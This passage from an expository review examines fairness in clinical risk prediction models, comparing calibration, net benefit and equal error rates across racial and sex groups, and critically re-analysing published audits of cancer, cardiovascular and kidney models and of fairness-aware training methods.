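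The second experiment applied increasingly strong penalties for unequal error rates. A small penalty did little harm and improved calibration, because the unpenalised model had somewhat overstated risk. A large penalty made the error rates similar but clearly reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Most of this loss came from miscalibration rather than poorer ranking. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit, but the error rates then differed again.

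Part of this result follows from the choice of measure, since net benefit is highest when treatment decisions are made at the correct true risk. The experiment adds evidence that training for fairness did not improve the predictions enough to compensate. The researchers assumed that a statin reduces everyone's risk by 27.5%, and they used a version of net benefit that subtracts the harms of treatment from the reduction in risk. Their formula simplifies to $\rho(1-t)\,\mathrm{NB}$, where $\rho$ is the relative risk reduction. A gain of ten net true positives per 1,000 patients at the 7.5% threshold is therefore equivalent to about 2.5 prevented events.

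### When the argument fails

The argument holds only if outcomes are recorded correctly. If a hospital fails to record many of one group's events, a model calibrated to its records understates that group's risk. The group then gets treatment too late, and the delay does not show up in net benefit calculated from the same records.

It also requires enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. Suppose the clinic in the example has 1,000 patients from each group and only 500 places for the 1,000 people at 30% risk. If the clinic assigns places by lottery, each of these people has the same chance of treatment, but group A's net benefit falls by 16 and group B's by 47. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that shortages can produce such differences even when the model is calibrated in both groups.

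Treatment may also work better in one group than in another. If a drug's harm is the same for everyone, a group in which it prevents half as many events should have a treatment threshold twice as high. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with SCORE2, a European model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*. At a threshold of 3%, using SCORE2 instead of treating everyone lost 1.6 net true positives per 1,000 men and gained 3.4 per 1,000 women. The average was a gain of 0.9, which hides the loss among men. Treating all men can do better than using SCORE2 only if the men it scored below 3% had an average risk above 3%, so the model must have understated their risk.

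The average also treats a true positive as equally valuable in both sexes. In the meta-analysis the researchers used, lowering cholesterol prevented 28% of major vascular events in men and 15% in women. Weighting by these figures still favours SCORE2, but if the reduction in women were 12%, treating everyone would be better overall. Applying the same 3% threshold to both sexes assumes that unnecessary treatment harms women about half as much as it harms men. If the harm were equal, a 3% threshold for men would correspond to 5.6% for women. The researchers chose 3% to illustrate the method, and estimates of treatment effects by sex are often exploratory, so the example is not a reason to treat women later.

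Pfohl and colleagues accept that calibration can make a model seem fairer than it is when the model has too little information about a group, as in the earlier example of a hospital with poor records.

### The case for equal error rates

People who favor equal error rates focus first on the patients who turn out to need care. Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, studied a model that prompts oncologists to discuss patients' end-of-life wishes. If the model misses a dying patient, that patient may not get suitable care, while an unnecessary prompt leads at worst to a conversation. The researchers therefore put equal sensitivity first and accept some difference in false-positive rates, but they warn that doctors may start to ignore the alerts if one group has too many.

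Someone who prefers net benefit could reply that if an unnecessary conversation does almost no harm, the threshold should be very low. Doctors would then talk to nearly every patient, and sensitivity would be close to 100% in all groups. But doctors don't have time for that, so they have to choose whom to talk to first. This shortage of time is one of the conditions that most weaken the argument for a single calibrated threshold.

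Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, also judge fairness by error rates, but allow for differences that have a clinical reason. They follow the JustEFAB framework, under which a performance gap is unfair if it worsens a group's treatment because of who its members are and not because of clinical need.

### Lung-cancer models in a screening trial

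Gaur and colleagues tested two neural networks, Sybil and Venkadesh21, and an older regression model on 5,911 chest scans from 3,492 people in the National Lung Screening Trial, a US trial of heavy smokers. Sybil uses the whole scan, while Venkadesh21 uses nodules that people have already marked. The researchers tested each model at thresholds that gave it 90% specificity or 90% sensitivity overall, and at a risk of 6%, at which one screening protocol calls for another scan after three months. They calculated confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples.

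| Model | Group | Sensitivity at 90% overall specificity | Specificity at 90% overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil | Women | 0.66 (0.60–0.71) | 0.56 (0.54–0.58) |
| Sybil | Men | 0.53 (0.48–0.58) | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) |
| Sybil | White | 0.59 (0.55–0.63) | 0.50 (0.49–0.51) |
| Sybil | Black | 0.43 (0.24–0.63) | 0.59 (0.52–0.66) |
| Venkadesh21 | White | 0.69 (0.65–0.73) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) |
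| Venkadesh21 | Black | 0.39 (0.21–0.59) | 0.73 (0.66–0.80) |

The study called a gap substantial only if the two groups' intervals did not overlap. By this rule, Sybil did worse in men, and Venkadesh21 missed more cancers in Black participants. The study reported no substantial racial gap for Sybil, but Sybil's sensitivity was 16 percentage points lower in Black participants. A rough interval for that gap runs from −3 to 35 points, so the result is not evidence that Sybil performs equally well across racial groups.

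Only 28 of the malignant scans came from Black participants, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap in sensitivity only if the gap was about 25 points or more. Venkadesh21's gap was 30 points, with a rough interval of 12 to 48 points, but it was one of 126 comparisons of sensitivity or specificity and would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Some participants also contributed several scans, so the interval should probably be wider.

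The researchers then looked for clinical explanations. For each of the ten characteristics that differed most between two groups, they compared the groups separately among people with and without it. They ruled out a characteristic as an explanation if the gap persisted in either comparison. For example, high blood pressure was more common in Black participants, but among people who had it, Venkadesh21's sensitivity was 0.19 for Black participants and 0.65 for White participants. The researchers therefore ruled it out and judged the racial gap unfair.

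However, the published figures imply that the model found three of 16 malignant scans from Black participants with high blood pressure and eight of 12 from those without it. The rate for Black participants without high blood pressure, 67%, is close to the 71% for White participants without it, so nearly all of the gap comes from the other 16 scans. That is too few to identify a cause, although the small number does not make the gap fair.

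The gap between men and women in Sybil's AUC shrank to four points and was no longer significant when the researchers compared people of similar height. They still called the gap unfair, because height has no strong link with lung cancer. Few women in the trial were as tall as most of the men, so it is hard to separate the effects of sex and height in these data. In other cases, the researchers accepted a clinical explanation. For example, the older regression model raised more false alarms among people who had not finished high school, but these people were older and had larger nodules, both known risk factors.

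At the 6% threshold, Venkadesh21's sensitivity was 0.75 in Black participants and 0.89 in White participants. In this sample, using the model instead of ordering early follow-up scans for everyone increased net benefit by 29 per 1,000 scans in White participants and by 4 per 1,000 in Black participants. If the model had missed one more cancer among Black participants, its net benefit for them would have been lower than that of ordering early scans for everyone.

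Gaur and colleagues treated each scan as malignant or benign and did not use censoring weights. A scan would count as benign if the participant left the trial before a diagnosis, and the audit cannot show whether this happened more often in one group.

### A cancer mortality model with no racial gap

Ganta and colleagues tested their model, which predicts death within 180 days, on 43,274 cancer patients at Mount Sinai in New York. Of these patients, 4,798 had died. Before the test, the hospital's clinical leaders decided that they would consider the model free of racial bias if the ratio of any two groups' error rates was between 0.80 and 1.25.

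| Group | Deaths | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 373 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Black | 1,209 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| White | 2,268 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Other or unknown | 936 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Every ratio fell within the permitted range. The sample was large enough to reveal a meaningful gap in sensitivity, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five percentage points between Black and White patients and seven between Asian and White patients. The permitted range allowed much larger differences, since a ratio of 0.80 could mean a sensitivity of 0.56 in one group and 0.70 in another. The published intervals for the ratios are too narrow given the number of deaths in each group, but corrected intervals for the sensitivity ratios would still lie well inside the permitted range.

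The researchers left out 42 Native American patients, nine of whom had died, and reported no separate results for Hispanic patients, although 602 of them had died.

Equal error rates also do not establish that the model is well calibrated for each group. Among flagged patients, 28% of Black patients and 21% of White patients died, compared with 7% and 5% among unflagged patients. The higher death rates among Black patients in both categories may mean that the model understates their risk relative to White patients, but differences in case mix could produce the same pattern. Death rates among patients with scores near the threshold would help to distinguish these explanations.

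Follow-up is a larger weakness. The researchers set the prediction period by counting back six months from each patient's last recorded vital status, so they did not need censoring weights. But for patients who died, they used data from the last 30 days of life. A doctor cannot choose data that way, because nobody knows in advance who will die. People five months from death are probably harder to identify than people in their last month, and the audit could have missed a gap that appears only at that earlier stage. Ganta and colleagues note that the national death index records some deaths late and is less reliable for minority patients. The analysis would count patients with unrecorded deaths as survivors.

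A smaller audit shows that a model can pass or fail depending on the rule used. *Development of a Mortality Prediction Model for Incarcerated Adults* tested a Cox model at a two-year risk threshold of 5%. Sensitivity was 40.1% in Hispanic people and 51.1% in White people, a ratio of 0.78, which would fail Mount Sinai's test. But the two groups' intervals imply that the 11-point gap could be anywhere from about −1 to 22 points, so it would not be statistically significant.

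## What happens to the gaps when the model is changed

A developer who finds a performance gap can add or remove a predictor, train the model differently, or adjust its predictions afterwards. Any of these changes can narrow one gap while widening another. An auditor therefore has to repeat every measure on the new model and check whether a gap shrank because predictions improved for one group or because they worsened for another.

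### Race as a predictor of cancer recurrence

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, compared four Cox models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return within three years. They used data on 4,230 Kaiser patients in Southern California who had surgery between 2008 and 2013. The race-neutral model leaves out race and ethnicity. The race-sensitive model includes them and lets their effect vary with cancer stage. The interaction model lets every predictor's effect vary by group, and the stratified model is fitted separately for each group. The researchers fitted each model on four fifths of the patients, predicted risk for the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until every patient had a prediction.

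They calculated error rates at a threshold of 5%, because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

| Group | Recurrences missed, race-neutral | Race-sensitive | False-positive rate, race-neutral | Race-sensitive | AUC, race-neutral | Race-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69% | 64% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65% | 75% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
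| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70% | 76% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The race-neutral model missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than in White patients. It was also poorly calibrated for Black patients, with a slope of 1.51 (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93), so its predictions were too low for those at high risk. Adding race to the model brought the slope to 1.09.

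Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on most measures, including ranking. Their calibration result supports this, but ranking did not improve for any group. The range of AUCs narrowed from 7.3 to 4.7 points only because the model became worse at ranking Black patients. The gap in false-positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 points.

Adding race also left the total number of missed recurrences almost unchanged. Judging by each group's recurrence rate, the model missed about nine fewer recurrences in minority patients and about nine more in White patients. Predicted risks rose in the minority groups and fell in White patients, which changed who crossed the threshold.

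Changes in net benefit also differed by group. As a share of the maximum possible, net benefit fell from 62.7% to 60.4% in White patients and from 72.5% to 70.9% in Black patients, but rose by one to two percentage points in the other groups. For Hispanic patients, both models had a lower net benefit than monitoring everyone intensively (67.5%). The study reports no intervals for these figures.

The two more flexible models had lower AUCs in every group, and the interaction model's calibration slope was 0.58 in Asian and Pacific Islander patients. One would expect a slope that low from fitting many group-specific weights to about 60 recurrences.

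*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* found a similar trade-off between groups. The model was well calibrated in all groups when it included race. Without race, it overstated risk in some groups and understated it in others. Including race also meant that the model flagged more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who would.

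The loss from removing race can be smaller than the difference in event rates suggests. In the model for people who use cocaine or methamphetamine, Harris and colleagues estimate that removing race would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by about three percentage points, and by more at higher risks. But their coefficient of 0.11 implies a drop of at most 2.75 points, at a risk of 50%. Event rates in Black and White patients differed by 15 points, so the other predictors accounted for most of the difference. If the model were refitted without race, the other predictors could account for some of the rest.

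Including race in a model can also compensate for poor records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two models of ten-year colorectal cancer risk, one of which lets the weight on family history differ between Black and White participants. If doctors record family history less accurately for Black patients, "no family history" is weaker evidence of low risk for them, but a race-blind model gives it the same weight for everyone.

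### The case for leaving race out

The strongest evidence for removing race from a model comes from kidney care. Until 2021, the usual equation for kidney function gave Black patients results about 16% to 21% higher than those of other patients with the same blood test result (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their kidney function result falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would have been 18 without the adjustment got about 21 with it, and couldn't start building up time until the disease got worse. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes years of such delays.

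The national transplant network required programmes to submit corrections for Black patients already on the waiting list, and Oza reports that more Black patients then received transplants. This increase reflects both the new equation and the corrections, so it doesn't measure the equation's effect alone.

The race term in the kidney equation made Black patients look healthier and delayed their care, whereas the one in the colorectal model raised their predicted risk and led to more monitoring. Evidence from one is therefore not enough to decide what to do about the other. Removing the race term has drawbacks even in the kidney equation. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which race-free equations underestimated kidney function by different amounts in Black and White people.

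Other objections to race terms do not depend on accuracy. According to Harris and colleagues, the developers of PREVENT left race out because readers might take it to imply a genetic cause, and offered an optional measure of neighbourhood deprivation instead. Harris and colleagues reply that a neighbourhood average can be wrong for an individual. Khor and colleagues describe a conflict between treating patients with the same clinical characteristics alike, which favours leaving race out, and giving more care to groups with worse outcomes, which does not.

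By late 2026, more and more specialties and institutions were giving up tools that use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). But McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted the race-free kidney equation unevenly. The California Health Care Foundation attributes this to divided responsibility, with clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each controlling part of the process. Its *Eliminating Harmful Race-Based Clinical Algorithms* (2026) cites a coalition in New York City as proof that several health systems can act together quickly.

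### Race-free and parity-constrained stroke models

Removing a group label can change how a model ranks patients from different groups against each other, as it did when Wang and colleagues dropped sex from their light-chain model. It has little effect on ranking within a group, because a simple race term in a Cox model raises or lowers everyone in the group by the same factor. This matters for stroke, where earlier tests found a C-index of 0.64 to 0.69 in Black people and 0.76 in White people, according to *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, and newer machine-learning methods did not help.

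*Exploring trade-offs in equitable stroke risk prediction* (Engelhard, Wojdyla and colleagues, 2025) compared removing race from the model with training methods that limit the difference between the groups' predictions. According to the review, these training methods narrowed the ranking gap between groups but worsened calibration within each group.

Some loss of calibration is unavoidable if the constraint is strong, because equal predictions conflict with calibration when event rates differ between groups, as they do for stroke. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018) raised a related objection, that equal predictions may require the model to ignore clinical features associated with both group and outcome, which can reduce performance for everyone.

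### Relaxing proportional hazards

A developer can also choose a more flexible model without mentioning fairness in the training at all. Nagpal, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Cox Mixtures for Survival Regression*, combined several Cox models, each with its own baseline survival curve $S_k(t)$. A neural network estimates the probability $\pi_k(x)$ that a patient belongs to each hidden cluster, and the prediction is the weighted average:

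$$S(t\mid x)=\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,S_k(t)^{\exp(f_k(x))}$$

Hazards are proportional within each cluster but not overall, so two patients' predicted survival curves can cross. Training alternates between estimating each patient's cluster from the current model and refitting each cluster's Cox model to the patients assigned to it.

The researchers tested the model on the light-chain data, seriously ill hospital patients (SUPPORT) and women with breast cancer from US cancer registries (SEER). The table shows results at the time by which three quarters of the recorded events had happened. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and Kaplan–Meier survival across 20 bins of patients.

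| Patients | C-index, ordinary Cox | C-index, mixture | Calibration error, ordinary Cox | Best other model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light chain, all | 0.662 | 0.794 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Light chain, women | 0.674 | 0.791 | 0.088 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| SUPPORT, all | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| SUPPORT, non-White | 0.691 | 0.694 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| SEER, all | 0.808 | 0.827 | 0.072 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
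| SEER, non-White | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.076 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Nagpal and colleagues report large gains for minorities. Their mixture model was much better calibrated than the ordinary Cox model in two of the three datasets, but its advantage over the best of the other models was less than one standard error in every row. They also say that it ranked SUPPORT's minority patients better than every other method. That was true at the two earlier times they tested, but not at the one shown here, where a survival forest scored 0.697.

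In the light-chain data, at least, the gain over the ordinary Cox model did not require hidden clusters or a neural network. A Weibull model whose shape and scale both depend on the patient's characteristics also allows non-proportional hazards, and its C-index for all patients was 0.791, almost the same as the mixture's 0.794.

The standard errors leave out the variation from training, because the researchers computed them from 100 bootstrap resamples of the combined cross-validation predictions without refitting the models. They also reported results for each method's best settings, which they apparently chose using the same predictions. This favours the mixture, because they tried 24 settings for it and three for the ordinary Cox model.

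In SUPPORT, the mixture's calibration error was more than twice as high for non-White patients as for all patients. Much of this gap comes from the smaller sample. With about 96 non-White patients in each bin, even a perfect model would have an average error of nearly 0.04, compared with less than 0.02 for the whole dataset.

Nagpal and colleagues also removed race from the SEER model. The C-index fell by 1.7% in non-White patients and 1.4% overall, while calibration error rose by 21% in non-White patients and 11% overall. The 21% rise is only 0.0035 in absolute terms, about one and a half standard errors, so the evidence that ranking got worse is stronger than the evidence that calibration did.

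### Training for the worst-off patients

Ordinary training minimises the average loss (the model's error on the training data). Distributionally robust training instead minimises the highest average loss in any subgroup that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the patients. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.2 for eight patients and 1.2 for two, while another has 0.35 for the eight and 0.7 for the two. The first has the lower average, 0.40 against 0.42. With $\alpha=0.2$, robust training would select the second, because the fifth of patients with the highest loss average 0.7 instead of 1.2.

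If every patient has a separate loss $\ell_i$, the worst subgroup is simply the share $\alpha$ with the highest losses. The training objective can then be written as

$$\min_{\theta,\eta}\;\eta+\frac1\alpha\,E\bigl[\max(0,\ell_i(\theta)-\eta)\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ is a cutoff below which a patient's loss no longer counts. This needs no group labels, which is the attraction of the method in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis* and its 2024 successor. It also limits the loss of every demographic group larger than $\alpha$. The limit may be loose, though, since the patients with the highest losses may just be low-risk people from all groups who unexpectedly had the event.

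The Cox model does not give every patient a separate loss. A patient who has the event at time $T_i$ contributes

$$\ell_i=\log\sum_{j:\,T_j\ge T_i}e^{f(x_j)}-f(x_i)$$

where $f$ is the predicted log-hazard and the sum covers everyone still under observation. Censored patients have no term of their own but appear in other people's. In the eight-patient cohort, a model that gives everyone the same risk has a loss of $\log 8=2.08$ for A1's event at year two and $\log 4=1.39$ for B3's at year six. The average is 1.84 in group A and 1.67 in group B, although the model knows equally little about both. A's loss is higher only because its events came when more people were under observation. If a trainer calculated the loss within group B alone, B1's term would fall from $\log 7$ to $\log 4$ with no change in the prediction.

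A method that looks for the highest Cox loss can therefore favour the group with early events instead of the group with poor predictions.

### Penalties and later adjustments

A fairness penalty adds a measure of unfairness to the training loss. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) found that this typically improves the penalised criterion. But the strong penalties that Pfohl and colleagues tested on heart risk also reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group.

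Post-processing changes a model's output without changing the model itself. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, take a weighted average of the original prediction and that of a simpler model. They choose the weights to reduce unfairness while keeping the result close to the original. Doctors do not need to enter the patient's group to use the result. For survival models, however, they measure unfairness by how far a group's average predicted survival is from the population's, so their measure has the same drawbacks as other independence measures.

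### Three neural Cox models for prostate cancer

*Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty and a form of robust training in models that predicted death from any cause, using data on 418,968 men from a US cancer registry who had their prostate removed. An earlier study had tried balancing the training data by race and fitting a separate model for each race, without success.

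All three models use the same neural network. The baseline minimises the ordinary Cox loss. The penalised model adds the squared difference between each group's average log-hazard and the overall average, a version of the Keya penalty described earlier. The robust model minimises the highest average Cox loss among five named racial and ethnic groups and the whole cohort, and always compares a man who died with everyone still under observation. Unlike the method without labels, it requires each man's group during training. None of the models uses race as a predictor, so they can change Black men's relative risk only through related characteristics, such as area income. For example, 28% of Black men and 9% of White men lived in areas in the lowest income category in 2012.

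The cross-group C-index here uses pairs with exactly one man from the group, whichever man died first.

| Group | Within group: baseline | Penalised | Robust | Cross-group: baseline | Penalised | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Black | 0.681 | 0.691 | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.696 |
| Hispanic | 0.685 | 0.686 | 0.687 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.697 |
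| Asian | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.668 | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| Other | 0.676 | 0.690 | 0.688 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.692 |

Black men gained one to two points on both measures, and White men lost up to one point. The overall C-index fell from 0.694 to 0.688 with the penalty and to 0.689 with robust training.

The published intervals are too narrow for the small groups. The within-group C-index for Asian men has a margin of 0.006, which by the usual formula would require about 9,500 deaths. The study included only 7,846 Asian men. The researchers also do not describe a separate test set. They trained on 80% of the men and used the other 20% to decide when to stop training, so the results may be too favourable.

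The calibration results look much more dramatic:

| Group | Integrated Brier score: baseline | Penalised | Robust | Calibration index: baseline | Penalised | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.287 | 0.286 | 0.287 | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.427 |
| White | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.299 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
| Black | 0.367 | 0.311 | 0.197 | 0.518 | 0.468 | 0.299 |
| Hispanic | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.206 | 0.385 | 0.490 | 0.345 |
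| Asian | 0.206 | 0.220 | 0.244 | 0.363 | 0.431 | 0.413 |
| Other | 0.224 | 0.240 | 0.170 | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.293 |

Robust training improved both figures for Black, Hispanic and other men, and worsened them for White and Asian men. The penalty helped Black men but worsened both figures for all three smaller groups. Do and colleagues call these effects "more variable", which understates the harm.

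If these figures are right, none of the three models produced usable survival probabilities. The calibration index averages over the whole follow-up period, so 0.437 means that predicted survival was wrong by 44 percentage points on average. The index for the Pooled Cohort Equations was between 0.012 and 0.030 in *Cohort design and natural language processing to reduce bias*. All three models also had worse Brier scores than the $0.5^2=0.25$ that would result from giving every man a 50% chance of survival at every time.

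A calculation error seems more likely than predictions this bad. Do and colleagues turned the network's scores into probabilities with the Breslow estimator, which sets the baseline hazard so that total predicted hazard equals the number of deaths in the data used. That should make the average prediction roughly right, even if the model ranks patients poorly. They also integrated up to the longest follow-up time, when few men remain and censoring weights can become extreme. The paper doesn't explain how the calibration curve handled censored patients.

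The robust model's figures are also inconsistent with each other. The baseline's five Brier scores, weighted by group size, average 0.287, which matches its overall score. The robust model's Brier scores average 0.278 with the same weighting, but its overall score is 0.287. Its calibration indices average 0.413, but its overall index is 0.427.

The fall from 0.518 to 0.299 in Black men is therefore weak evidence of better calibration. For example, if the baseline hazard was far too high, any model that gave Black men lower scores would look better calibrated for them, even if it ranked them too low relative to White men.

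The researchers also made a more persuasive comparison that doesn't use the probabilities, looking at actual survival among the quarter of men with the highest predicted risk. With the baseline model, Black men in this quarter died significantly sooner than the others, so the model had ranked their risk too low. With either alternative model, survival no longer differed significantly between groups. If Black men were represented in proportion, roughly 14,000 would be in this quarter, enough to make the result informative for them, though it is less informative for Asian men. The result still needs confirmation in patients outside the training data.

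### Recalibration by group

If a model ranks patients well within a group but gets the level of risk wrong, the simplest repair is to multiply that group's hazard by a constant $c_g$:

$$S_{\text{new}}(t\mid x)=S(t\mid x)^{c_g}$$

In the eight-patient cohort, a constant of 1.72 for group A and 5.74 for group B makes mean predicted risk equal to the Kaplan–Meier estimate in each:

| Measure | Before | After |
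|---|---|---|
| Predicted-to-observed ratio, A | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Predicted-to-observed ratio, B | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Concordance within A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Concordance within B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A before B | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B before A | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Overall C-index | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Recalibration has corrected the level of predicted risk in both groups without changing the order of patients within either group. B1 still ranks below B3, although B1 had the event first. Fixing that would take better predictors or different weights. Recalibration does change how patients from different groups rank against each other, here in B's favour.

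A single constant also can't correct predictions that are too spread out. In the *Cohort design* study, recalibrating the Pooled Cohort Equations to the sample's average risk did not improve calibration, and the slopes were between 0.60 and 0.88. A second constant for the slope can correct this if the group has enough events. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* found that using both constants brought the equations' net benefit close to its maximum in the whole cohort of one multiethnic US study, but it did not recalibrate by group.

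Correcting an error that affects everyone can move more people across a treatment threshold in some groups than in others. In *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients*, the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk for US veterans in all four race-sex groups, and re-estimating the model's weights improved calibration. The new equations moved 18.6% of White men from above the statin threshold to below it, compared with 13.6% of Black men, 5.2% of Black women and 3.9% of White women.

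For small groups, the recalibration constant is uncertain. With 25 events, its relative standard error is about 20%, so recalibrating predictions that were only 10% too high would probably make them worse. At Kaiser, PREVENT overestimated risk by 39% for Korean members, an error large enough to correct with the 100 or more events available. Its predictions were only 4% too high for Southeast Asian groups other than Vietnamese, so a correction there would mostly add noise. Recalibration also relies on accurate outcome records.

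Recalibrating by group has nearly the same effect as adding a race term to a Cox model, so the same objections apply. It also requires knowing the patient's group at the time of prediction, and the developer has to choose how to define the groups. At Kaiser, for example, using one constant for all Asian members would divide their predicted risks by about 1.18. Predicted risk would still be about 18% too high for Korean members, and for Filipino members it would go from 6% too high to about 10% too low.
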